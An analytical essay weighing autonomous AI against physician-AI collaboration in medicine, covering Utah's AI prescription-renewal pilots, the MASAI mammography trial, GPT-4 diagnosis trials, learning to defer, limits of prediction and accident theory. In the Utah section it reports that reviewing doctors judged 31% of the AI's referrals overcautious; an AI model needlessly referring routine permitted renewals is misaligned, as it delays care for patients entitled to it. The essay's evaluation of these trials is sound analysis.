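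Emanuel explained in an interview for Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are likely to add errors. A system that is right in 999 of 1,000 cases makes one mistake. Even a doctor who always catches that mistake makes the results worse by overruling two correct answers, if all errors count equally. As the system improves, its supervisor has to be more selective about overruling it. However, Emanuel's 99.9% is hypothetical, and the studies the essay cites report no accuracy close to that for difficult diagnoses.

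The essay concludes from these claims that autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". People would still perform surgery, deliver babies and carry out other physical procedures. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that the essay also makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

### Caveats and financial interests

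Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. They also mention studies in which doctors did as well as AI or better, including some on patients with atypical symptoms and on an intermittent heart-rhythm disorder. Language models can still behave unpredictably when researchers deliberately try to make them fail. Autonomous systems are also hard to test on real patients because no settled way exists to approve them, pay for their work or assign liability for their mistakes. Emanuel told Southwick that AI will "inevitably" make mistakes, and that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose. Not knowing the doctors' rate weakens his case more than he suggests, because the whole argument is a comparison of error rates.

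The essay applies its standards for evidence somewhat unevenly. It sets aside a review of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. But as epocrates points out, newer models have also replaced several of the models behind the essay's best results. Better models may well have widened AI's lead since then, but a result from an outdated model is still evidence about that model, whichever side it favours.

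Two of the four also stand to gain if hospitals accept the argument. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company, and his father Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend, and suggests that someone without a conflict of interest should write a rebuttal to each. Doctors have a stake on the other side, as Wachter has admitted about himself. These interests don't show that either side is wrong, but they are good reasons to want trials run by people with no stake in the results.

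Wachter (2026), whom the essay criticises by name, accepts part of its argument. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, he agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when it has a "curated set of facts", and that doctors may then get in the way. But he doubts whether patients can supply those facts. He cites an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described a case to it than when it received a written vignette.

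In a reply that Wachter published alongside his own comments, Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that these laypeople were describing somebody else's symptoms. One read that the patient had the worst headache of their life but told the AI about a "bad headache". They argue that someone who had the headache would have described it more strongly. They also cite a study of 461 real visits in which AI questioned the patients directly and gave better treatment recommendations than the doctors, who could see the AI's advice. This is good evidence that AI can do well without a vignette, although the study assessed the quality of the advice, not how the patients fared.

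### Better on average, better on every case

Even if all the essay's evidence is sound, a system that makes fewer errors on average may be worse for some patients. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 patients have ordinary symptoms and 100 have unusual ones.

| Who decides | Ordinary patients right (of 900) | Unusual patients right (of 100) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 810 | 85 | 895 |
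| AI | 882 | 60 | 942 |
| AI for ordinary patients, doctor for unusual ones | 882 | 85 | 967 |

The AI is clearly better than the doctor overall, but giving it every case would lead to 25 avoidable errors. In the last arrangement, the doctor decides some cases and the AI decides the rest. She doesn't check the AI's answers, so the evidence that people worsen a better system's results doesn't count against this arrangement.

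It is hard to recognise an unusual patient before the diagnosis is known, but the sorting need not be perfect. In this example, sending an unusual patient to the doctor adds 0.25 correct answers on average, and sending her an ordinary patient by mistake loses 0.08. The hospital would still gain correct answers overall if it sent her three ordinary patients for every unusual one. To sort patients this way, it would need to know where the AI is weak, which a single average from a trial does not show. It could start with the exceptions the essay names, such as atypical symptoms.

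An average can also hide the difference between misses and false alarms. Consistency gave Dawes's formulas their advantage, but it also means that a fault affects every patient to whom it applies. If a system overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs, it may do so in every clinic that uses the software.

A hospital could keep people involved without having a doctor approve each decision. It could send certain kinds of patients to doctors from the start, let the AI decide the rest, and have people check a sample of the results for patterns of error. Letting the AI decide some cases alone is therefore easier to defend than removing people altogether.

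### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages of review for Doctronic's AI, which renews prescriptions. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

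The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. It can handle about 190 common medicines, excluding controlled substances such as opioids. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The system checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It passes the case to a doctor if the answers raise a concern, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. The state can end the agreement at any time. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a price of $4 per renewal and quotes Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, who calls the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

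The early results cannot support so strong a claim. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious. Out of every 100 requests, the AI would therefore have renewed about six or seven that a doctor wanted to look into further, and referred about nine that doctors thought it could have renewed.

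Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and the sample was small, though the state has begun an independent review. The results also measure agreement with doctors, who may be wrong. Nobody gave the same requests to ordinary clinics to see how many doubtful renewals they would have let through. With only 250 patients, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 1 in 80 even if none of them came to harm.

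The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the pilot only after it had started, asked the state in an April 2026 letter to suspend it immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects and whether the drug still works. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That is a fair answer about the risk to patients at that stage, but it doesn't show that the later stages will be safe.

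The more specific complaint is that the AI doesn't see the patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that the record may show kidney test results, a recent pregnancy or a note that a specialist has stopped the drug, and that such information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) adds that the AI cannot take the blood pressure of someone who asks for more blood-pressure tablets.

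The state nevertheless decided against making access to the record compulsory. It argues in its memorandum that ordinary care often falls short of that standard too. A doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of refill requests with little review of each, and Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills from the dispensing history alone. About 22% of adults in the state have no regular primary care provider, so some patients may otherwise run out of medicine. This is a practical form of the argument from comparative accuracy, although the state admits that there are no good national figures on how carefully doctors review refills.

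It also proposed tighter rules for particular drugs. Doctronic would have to stop renewing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. If the state requires a doctor's visit to make some renewals safe, it is already dividing the work by type of case. The office also wanted the company to drop its disclaimer of malpractice liability and a clause that limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees.

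Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that Utah has since approved an AI system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors. A first prescription is a harder test than a renewal, because no clinician has already decided that the patient should take the drug. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two other new pilots, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

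## The case for combining experts and AI

People who favour combining experts with AI think that always relying on one loses whatever the other does better. They expect better results to come from dividing the work well. If a doctor looks at the AI's answer and then decides, she has to spot its mistakes by herself. A hospital could instead let the AI determine how many doctors read a scan, get separate opinions from the doctor and the AI before comparing them, or send each case to whichever is more likely to get it right. Supporters think the review of 106 experiments shows that people and AI often work together badly, but doesn't settle whether a better arrangement would succeed.

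### A second reader for the riskiest scans

The largest randomised test of such an arrangement took place in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Screening finds cancer in about five women in a thousand, so the second radiologist nearly always confirms that the woman is healthy.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), described by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, used the second reader more selectively. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists looked at only after reading the image without the marks. In the comparison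 group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In both groups, radiologists decided which women to recall for more tests. They rolled a die before each session to choose which group's mammograms to read.

The team wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They should look harder and recall the patient more readily when they know that a mammogram is among the riskiest, and raise fewer false alarms when they know that the risk is low.

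The interim results show why this saved so much work. Of the first 39,996 women in the AI group, the 2,875 who scored 10 made up 7% but had 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, or about one for every 5,000 women. These figures cover only the cancers that radiologists found, so they may understate the number in the low-risk group, where each scan had a single reader who expected to see nothing.

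Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, reported the corresponding results for the whole trial, which had about 53,000 women in each group. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the comparison group, a reduction of 44.2%. They still found more cancers with AI (338, compared with 262 without it), and the rate of false alarms was almost the same.

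### The cancers that appeared later

Finding more cancers does not prove that screening has improved, because some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anybody. MASAI's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening fails to find and doctors then diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Interval cancers generally have a worse outlook than cancers found at screening.

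The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, covered all but 19 of the 105,934 women randomly assigned in the trial. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (93 women).

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers set beforehand. The MASAI team would accept up to 20% more interval cancers, given how much reading the new method might save. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, or 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The data are therefore compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers. Even 18% is within the margin, so the AI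 method narrowly passed, but the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

Choosing the margin was a value judgement. Twenty per cent of 1.76 per 1,000 is about 0.35, so the team was willing to risk roughly one additional interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. A health service that cannot staff its screening programme might accept that risk more readily than one with plenty of radiologists.

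Sensitivity here means the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. It was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355), a difference that chance alone would seldom produce. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. If most of those 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by more. Many would probably have been found at a later screening or not at all.

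Finding the cancer earlier will have helped some women. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some cancers of this kind never do. About half of the 23 were high-grade, the kind less likely to be harmless. Sensitivity rises by the same amount whether or not finding a cancer helps the patient, so the difference between 80.5% and 73.8% overstates the known benefit.

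### Why one cancer in five still escaped

Even with AI, screening missed 82 of the 420 known cancers. Some were probably invisible or had not yet started to grow. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which radiologists re-examined the previous mammograms of women with interval cancers and found highly suspicious signs in only 20–30% of the mammograms. If the same share applied in MASAI, better reading would have caught about 16 to 25 of the 82. The others would have been difficult or impossible to see on a mammogram, whoever read it.

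The AI also misses cancers. In earlier studies, the same version of Transpara gave about 45% of interval cancers a score of 10. The rest scored lower, so under MASAI's rules only one radiologist would have read those mammograms.

Radiologists could also dismiss a correct warning. The AI flagged about 1% of mammograms as the riskiest, 490 in the interim results, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false. They recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer, and cleared the other 301. Any cancer among those 301 would be one the AI had flagged correctly and radiologists had dismissed. Lång's team is checking which of the interval cancers were visible in hindsight, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

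Lund University's *AI-supported breast cancer screening* reports that the trial has already helped bring AI into several regional screening programmes in Sweden. Other countries have less reason to expect the same results, because all the reading took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine and one AI system, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists may rely on the AI too much once studies have reported that it is safe.

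### Other ways to share a mammogram

MASAI had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists added anything to the AI. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, measured this by comparing both AI alone and one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval from no difference to 9% more), while AI alone found 2% fewer (from 7% fewer to 4% more), according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. One radiologist plus AI also recalled 4% fewer women than two radiologists, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

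In these figures, the combination found slightly more cancers than either the radiologists or the AI. However, the two intervals overlap, and the comparison is incomplete because it leaves out the AI's false alarms.

Results from screening programmes elsewhere are consistent with MASAI's. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, while recalls fell by about a fifth and the reading workload by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women either way. Neither study assigned women at random, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the gain.

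Showing a radiologist the AI's findings can also help. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, cancer detection was 13.8% higher with AI support, with no significant change in recalls. Supporters of combining experts and AI argue that the best arrangement depends on the task and on who is available to do it.

### Two opinions before the discussion

Reading a mammogram means answering a fairly narrow question about a single image. General diagnosis is less clear-cut, and the AI used for it is often a language model that can generate arguments for its answer. Those arguments may sway a doctor before she has formed her own view.

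Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to prevent this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They adapted GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, so that doctor and AI would each assess a case separately. The AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. The doctor could discuss this summary before giving a final answer. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The AI gave its opinion first for 27 doctors and second for the other 43. Other doctors marked the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing where they came from.

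Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources such as medical databases and Google, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctors did. The AI alone averaged 87% (the paper's abstract gives 90%, apparently the median). The difference between the AI alone and doctors with AI was not statistically significant, but the AI's figure comes from only 30 answers, too few to rule out a modest advantage for either.

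The 75% is also a weaker baseline than it looks, because it comes from the first answers of the doctors who went before the AI. The rise to 82% therefore compares the same doctors before and after the AI's input, and some of the improvement may come from considering the case a second time.

The separation did not fully work either. When the doctor went first, the AI received her answers along with the case and was told to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 29 such cases, the list the AI was meant to produce independently included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen a doctor's answers. Agreement from an AI that has already read the doctor's diagnosis is therefore poor evidence that she is right. A hospital could avoid this problem by running the AI first and hiding its answer until the doctor has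 given hers.

The AI's advice sometimes made doctors' answers worse. Among doctors who assessed a case before consulting the AI, marks for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the consultation, though they rose in 52.

Everett and colleagues credit their design for the overall improvement. An earlier trial by some of the same researchers used identical cases and an unmodified GPT-4, and doctors with access to it did not score significantly better than those without. The AI alone performed about as well in both trials. This is a reasonable argument that workflow matters, but the doctors also differed in their experience with AI. In the earlier trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. Only a trial that assigns similar doctors to the two versions of GPT-4 could separate these explanations.

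### A trial of treatment decisions

Parsons argued that a good record in diagnosis is weak evidence of skill in choosing treatment. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial published in *Nature Medicine*, tested treatment decisions directly. Ninety-two doctors answered questions about five written cases based on real patients, with new information arriving in stages. All could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4.

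One kind of decision the researchers had in mind is how to manage a 2 cm lump that a scan finds by chance in a patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may be best for a patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeated scans may suit one with a short life expectancy. A panel of experts agreed beforehand which answers deserved marks.

The 46 doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, and the 46 without it averaged 35.7%. After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, the gap was 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so the doctors with GPT-4 did not measurably improve on it. But the interval for that comparison is wide enough that either could be better by seven points or more.

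Doctors with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case, and their longer answers tended to earn more marks. When the researchers adjusted for answer length, the advantage shrank to 3.7 points. Graders gave marks for good suggestions and deducted none for bad ones, which favours anyone who lists more options. A separate check found little difference in potential harm, with graders judging 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those without it capable of severe harm. The trial shows that GPT-4 helped doctors think of more things that experts consider appropriate, but it can't show that patients would have been better off or that the plans would have matched what those patients wanted.

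The table sets the four trials that bear most directly on augmentation and complementarity side by side.

| Trial and measure | Experts alone | Experts with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, share of cancers found | 73.8% | 80.5% | not measured |
| ScreenTrustCAD, cancers found relative to two radiologists | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| Diagnosis in written cases, average score | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
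| Treatment in written cases, average score | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |

MASAI and both trials with written cases show augmentation, while only ScreenTrustCAD provides even weak evidence of complementarity. Augmentation may be enough for a Swedish screening programme, since the realistic alternative is two radiologists and the AI method needs far fewer readings. The results give less support for having doctors review every diagnosis a language model makes, because the model did at least as well without them.

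Jonathan Chen, a senior researcher on both trials with written cases, told Cohen for *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* that he used to say "human plus computer is going to do better than either one by itself". But the treatment trial made him question which tasks humans and computers should each do.

### Learning who should take which case

In the trials with written cases, the doctor and the AI both worked on every case, and the doctor still had to judge when to believe the AI. In a method called learning to defer, a computer program makes that choice for her by assigning each new case to either her or the AI.

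Suppose a hospital wants to divide 1,000 scans between a doctor and an AI system. It has past scans with the doctor's answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer. It uses these to estimate how often the doctor and the AI are each wrong on different kinds of scan. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Kind of scan | Number | AI's errors | Doctor's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 700 | 14 | 42 |
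| Blurred | 200 | 40 | 60 |
| Taken after surgery | 100 | 15 | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 69 | 107 |

An older approach, rejection learning, considers only the AI and sends the doctor the cases that are hardest for it. In this example, those are the blurred scans. These are even harder for the doctor, so sending them to her raises the total from 69 errors to 89. Learning to defer compares the AI with the doctor and sends her only the scans taken after surgery. This lowers the total to 59 errors, fewer than either would make alone, a result called complementarity.

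*Predict Responsibly* (2017) puts this in mathematical form. Let *s* be 1 if the program passes a case to the expert and 0 if the AI answers it. Then, for each case:

system's error = (1 − *s*) × AI's error + *s* × expert's error

The program learns from past cases to minimize the average of this quantity. In practice, it should hand a case to the expert when the expert's estimated chance of error is lower than the AI's. Real programs use many details of a case at once, so nobody has to sort the scans into three kinds by hand.

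In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier together with a "rejector", which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer each case. Training them together allows the AI to specialise. If the doctor will read every scan done after surgery, the AI can do badly on those and concentrate on blurred ones. If this cuts its errors on blurred scans from 40 to 30, the system makes 49 errors in total, however badly the AI would do on the scans left to the doctor. Mozannar and Sontag expect specialisation to help most when data are scarce or the model is simple. But such an AI could be dangerous if a clinic used it without the doctor.

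Everett and colleagues describe a study in which Wilder and others applied the idea to pathologists looking for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Wilder's team trained a model to be most accurate where the pathologists were weakest and to decide when to hand over to them. *Preferential Mixture-of-Experts* (2021) describes a variant that favours the human expert from the start and uses a human-readable rule to show when to follow her. This may appeal to those who want experts to keep control, because a doctor can inspect the rule and object to it.

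### Records, and what happens when cases change

The method needs more data than an ordinary AI system. The doctor must have answered without seeing the AI's opinion, or the records will not show what she can do alone. The AI's answers must come from cases it did not see in training. The hospital also needs the right answer for all of these cases, but earlier decisions may have hidden it, as in the bail study.

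Rare diseases make this harder. Ten thousand screening mammograms contain about 50 cancers. If a hospital divided these evenly among ten kinds of scan, it would have only five cancers of each kind for comparing the doctor's misses with the AI's. Doctors also differ, so a rule fitted to one radiologist may send the wrong scans to another. The records are still essential, because a "no free lunch" theorem shows that no general method of combining two assessors is guaranteed to help. Combining doctor and AI also helps little if they fail on the same cases.

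Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, let the program choose the past cases on which the expert's answer would be most useful, so that she has to label fewer. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) looks for cases on which experts have consistently agreed. The system can copy the experts' decisions in those cases, or leave the cases to them, and rely on recorded outcomes for the rest. This is sensible when the outcomes are poor data, but experts who agree may share a bias.

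A rule learned from old cases can also go out of date. Suppose the hospital in the example buys a new scanner, and the AI's error rate on ordinary scans rises from 2% to 10% while the doctor's stays at 6%. The program still sends all 700 ordinary scans to the AI, which now makes 70 errors on them where the doctor would have made 42. The hospital may not notice for a long time, because the doctor no longer reads those scans and so there are no new answers from her to compare with the AI's. Her skill may also change if she sees only unusual cases.

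Software updates raise a similar problem for MASAI's simpler rule, which sorts mammograms by the AI's score alone. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can test new versions of the software against known outcomes. These tests would reveal a bad update, but not a change in the women screened or the machines used. To detect such changes, a hospital would have to keep giving doctors a random sample of the cases it would otherwise leave to the AI, then refit the rule when the results shift. This checking would take up some of the time the AI had saved.

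## The case that no arrangement can promise success

In the MASAI trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than radiologists working alone, but still missed cancers in 82 women. Some researchers expect some of these errors to remain no matter who makes the decisions. They base this partly on research into prediction and partly on research into accidents.

### Errors that no judge can avoid

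Suppose 1,000 patients are identical in every fact anyone could know about them, and each has an 80% chance of recovering without an operation. The best rule is to predict recovery for all of them, which will be wrong for about 200. A second judge who knows the same facts cannot tell which 200. If she changes the prediction for 100 patients, she will correct about 20 errors and introduce about 80, raising the total number of errors to about 260.

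The argument assumes that someone has to decide before the outcome is known, that the available facts do not determine the outcome, and that both judges have the same facts. The last assumption often fails. A nurse may have noticed something not in the record, and her opinion could then bring the number of errors below 200. But unless her information settles every case, some errors will remain.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, studied why predictions about people's lives go wrong, whether experts or algorithms make them. They use a standard formula:

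average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical on the available facts. Learning error is the average squared gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for such people. In the example, recovery counts as 1 and failure to recover as 0. A forecaster who gives every patient an 80% chance has an average squared error of 0.16, all of it irreducible. One who gives every patient a 90% chance has an error of 0.17, and the additional 0.01 is learning error.

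A better method, or more past cases of the same kind, can reduce only the learning error. Lundberg and colleagues explain that reducing the remaining error requires changing the task, for example by collecting different facts or predicting less far ahead.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Researchers cannot observe irreducible error directly, but they can ask many skilled people to predict the same thing and see how close the best of them gets. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) did this in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They used a study, then called Fragile Families, that had followed children in more than 4,000 American families from birth around 2000.

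The organisers gave 160 teams the data collected up to the age of nine, with 12,942 features for each child. The teams also received the outcomes at age 15 for 2,121 families to train their models. They had to predict six outcomes for other families: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household had experienced material hardship or eviction, and whether a parent had been laid off or had entered job training.

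The score, called R², is 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best model for grades scored 0.19, which means it removed 19% of the squared error and reduced the typical error by only about 10%. Scores for the other five outcomes were low too. The best models did only slightly better than a simple model that used four variables chosen by an expert. The choice of technique made little difference, and some families were much harder to predict than others.

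To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. The winning model predicted an average grade of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy they call Charles, but he reported 1.75. He attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him. That term he moved to the basement, where he often played video games. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered. No survey at age nine could have recorded the move to the basement. The interviewers also looked for questions the surveys should have asked, but found no small set that they thought would have improved the predictions much.

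### How far the result extends

The best score anyone achieved with these data was 0.19, and better methods might still raise it. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists competing explanations: the outcomes may be inherently unpredictable, scientists may understand child development poorly, or the sample may have been too small for machine learning. Only the first explanation describes irreducible error in the strict sense.

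In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked whether the organisers had, by chance, chosen six unusually difficult outcomes. Cantrell's team predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. In preliminary results from half the families, the median R² was 0.03. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, such as household income (0.53) and whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (0.63). But the best models usually improved very little on a model with a single feature.

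Bad luck in the choice of outcomes is therefore an unlikely explanation. But predictions from other data might be better, and Cantrell and colleagues didn't test the newest methods. They also point out that social services often predict only weeks or months ahead, which leaves less time for surprises than six years.

Adding a different kind of information can improve predictions more than adding cases. Cantrell and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than records covering far more people, largely because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models given essays by members of a group born in Britain in 1958 predicted about as well as genetic data or expert assessments, or better. This is good evidence that ordinary surveys leave out useful information,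 although the results come from one generation in one country.

The scores are also hard to compare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, while 23% had a parent in job training, so the same R² can mean different things for these two outcomes. Someone who predicted no evictions would be right about 94% of the time and still score slightly below 0, because R² is not an error rate.

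The Challenge is therefore strong evidence that a large amount of data and hundreds of capable researchers do not ensure accurate prediction. It cannot provide an error rate for medicine, because a nine-year-old's grades at 15 do not exist yet, whereas a tumour may already be there when a radiologist reads the scan. The tumour still has to be visible, though, and in the studies that the MASAI team cited, most interval cancers had left no highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

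### Trading misses for false alarms

Even with good information, an assessor has to set a threshold for how suspicious a case must look to be flagged. Lowering the threshold flags more ill people, but also more healthy people who look ill.

The first assessor from the earlier example finds 80% of ill people and clears 98% of healthy ones. The table starts with these rates in a group of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are ill, and shows what happens as the threshold falls. This assumes that the suspicion scores of ill and healthy people form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

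| Misses | False alarms | Additional false alarms for each additional ill person found |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 2,000 | |
| 100 | about 5,300 | about 33 |
| 10 | about 28,000 | about 250 |
| 1 | about 57,000 | about 3,200 |
| 0, with certainty | 99,000 | about 42,000 |

False alarms rise as an assessor tries to find every ill person, because the last ones to be found look healthier than most healthy people. Nobody knows in advance what the lowest score among the ill people will be, so the only way to be certain of missing no one is to flag everybody, regardless of the assessor's judgement.

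The exact numbers depend on the bell curves, and a test that completely separated ill from healthy people would have no such trade-off. When the scores overlap, somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra case found. The most cautious clinicians in the ovarian cancer example would have accepted nineteen unnecessary operations to find one more cancer. Even the first step in the table exceeds that ratio. A screening programme might accept it, since an additional scan does less harm than an operation.

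The trade-off applies to a given assessor with given information. A better assessor can reduce both kinds of error, or reduce one without increasing the other, as in the MASAI trial, where AI-supported screening found more cancers at the same specificity.

Adding a second reader can also reduce misses with fewer false alarms than lowering one reader's threshold. Suppose two readers each find 80% of ill people and clear 98% of healthy ones, and a clinic recalls anyone whom either of them flags. If their errors were independent, they would miss 40 of the 1,000 ill people and raise about 3,900 false alarms. A single reader who lowered their threshold enough to miss only 40 would raise about 12,500. A third reader would cut the misses to 8, but with about 5,800 false alarms. Real readers tend to overlook some of the same cases, so the gains would be smaller. Whether or not their errors are independent,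 adding readers under this rule never brings the misses to zero, and every new reader adds false alarms.

### Normal accidents

A third argument, about organisations, is that some technologies will occasionally have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this idea after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

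Perrow's argument depends on two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, where small faults in separate parts can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot understand at the time. The second is tight coupling, where events follow one another so quickly or rigidly that people have no chance to stop and think. An aircraft, for example, cannot stop in mid-air while the crew works out what has gone wrong. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they result from the way the system is built, not because they are common.

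He also doubted that more safeguards would solve the problem. Each one adds parts that can fail and signals that can confuse people, and may encourage managers to run the system faster or with fewer staff.

Other researchers replied that some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They found people who trained constantly, reported small mistakes and watched one another's work. In an emergency, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, regardless of rank. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could halt flight-deck operations if he saw a danger.

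The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and concluded that Perrow's explained the record better. No weapon had detonated by accident, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found many near misses, some of which safety measures had helped cause.

The two sides disagree less about guarantees than about how much good management can achieve. The Berkeley research shows that an organisation can keep its accident rate very low, but not that it can reduce the rate to zero. A weakness of Perrow's theory is that it is difficult to refute, because its supporters can count any accident as confirmation and treat a long period without one as luck. Detailed investigations help test the theory by showing whether better management could have prevented an accident.

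### The collision over Überlingen

One such investigation concerned a person and a machine that gave opposite instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The account below follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's federal bureau for air accident investigation.

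Air traffic controllers in Zurich were responsible for both aircraft. Two controllers were on duty, but one had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. The other was handling two workstations and two radio frequencies. Technicians were working on the system that night, so he had neither the visual warning of converging aircraft nor the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. He did not realise the visual warning was off. A delayed Airbus then needed help landing at Friedrichshafen, and he spent time trying to reach that airport on a faulty backup telephone.

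Meanwhile the Tupolev and the Boeing were approaching each other at right angles, both at about 36,000 feet. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision. His centre telephoned Zurich eleven times but could not get through.

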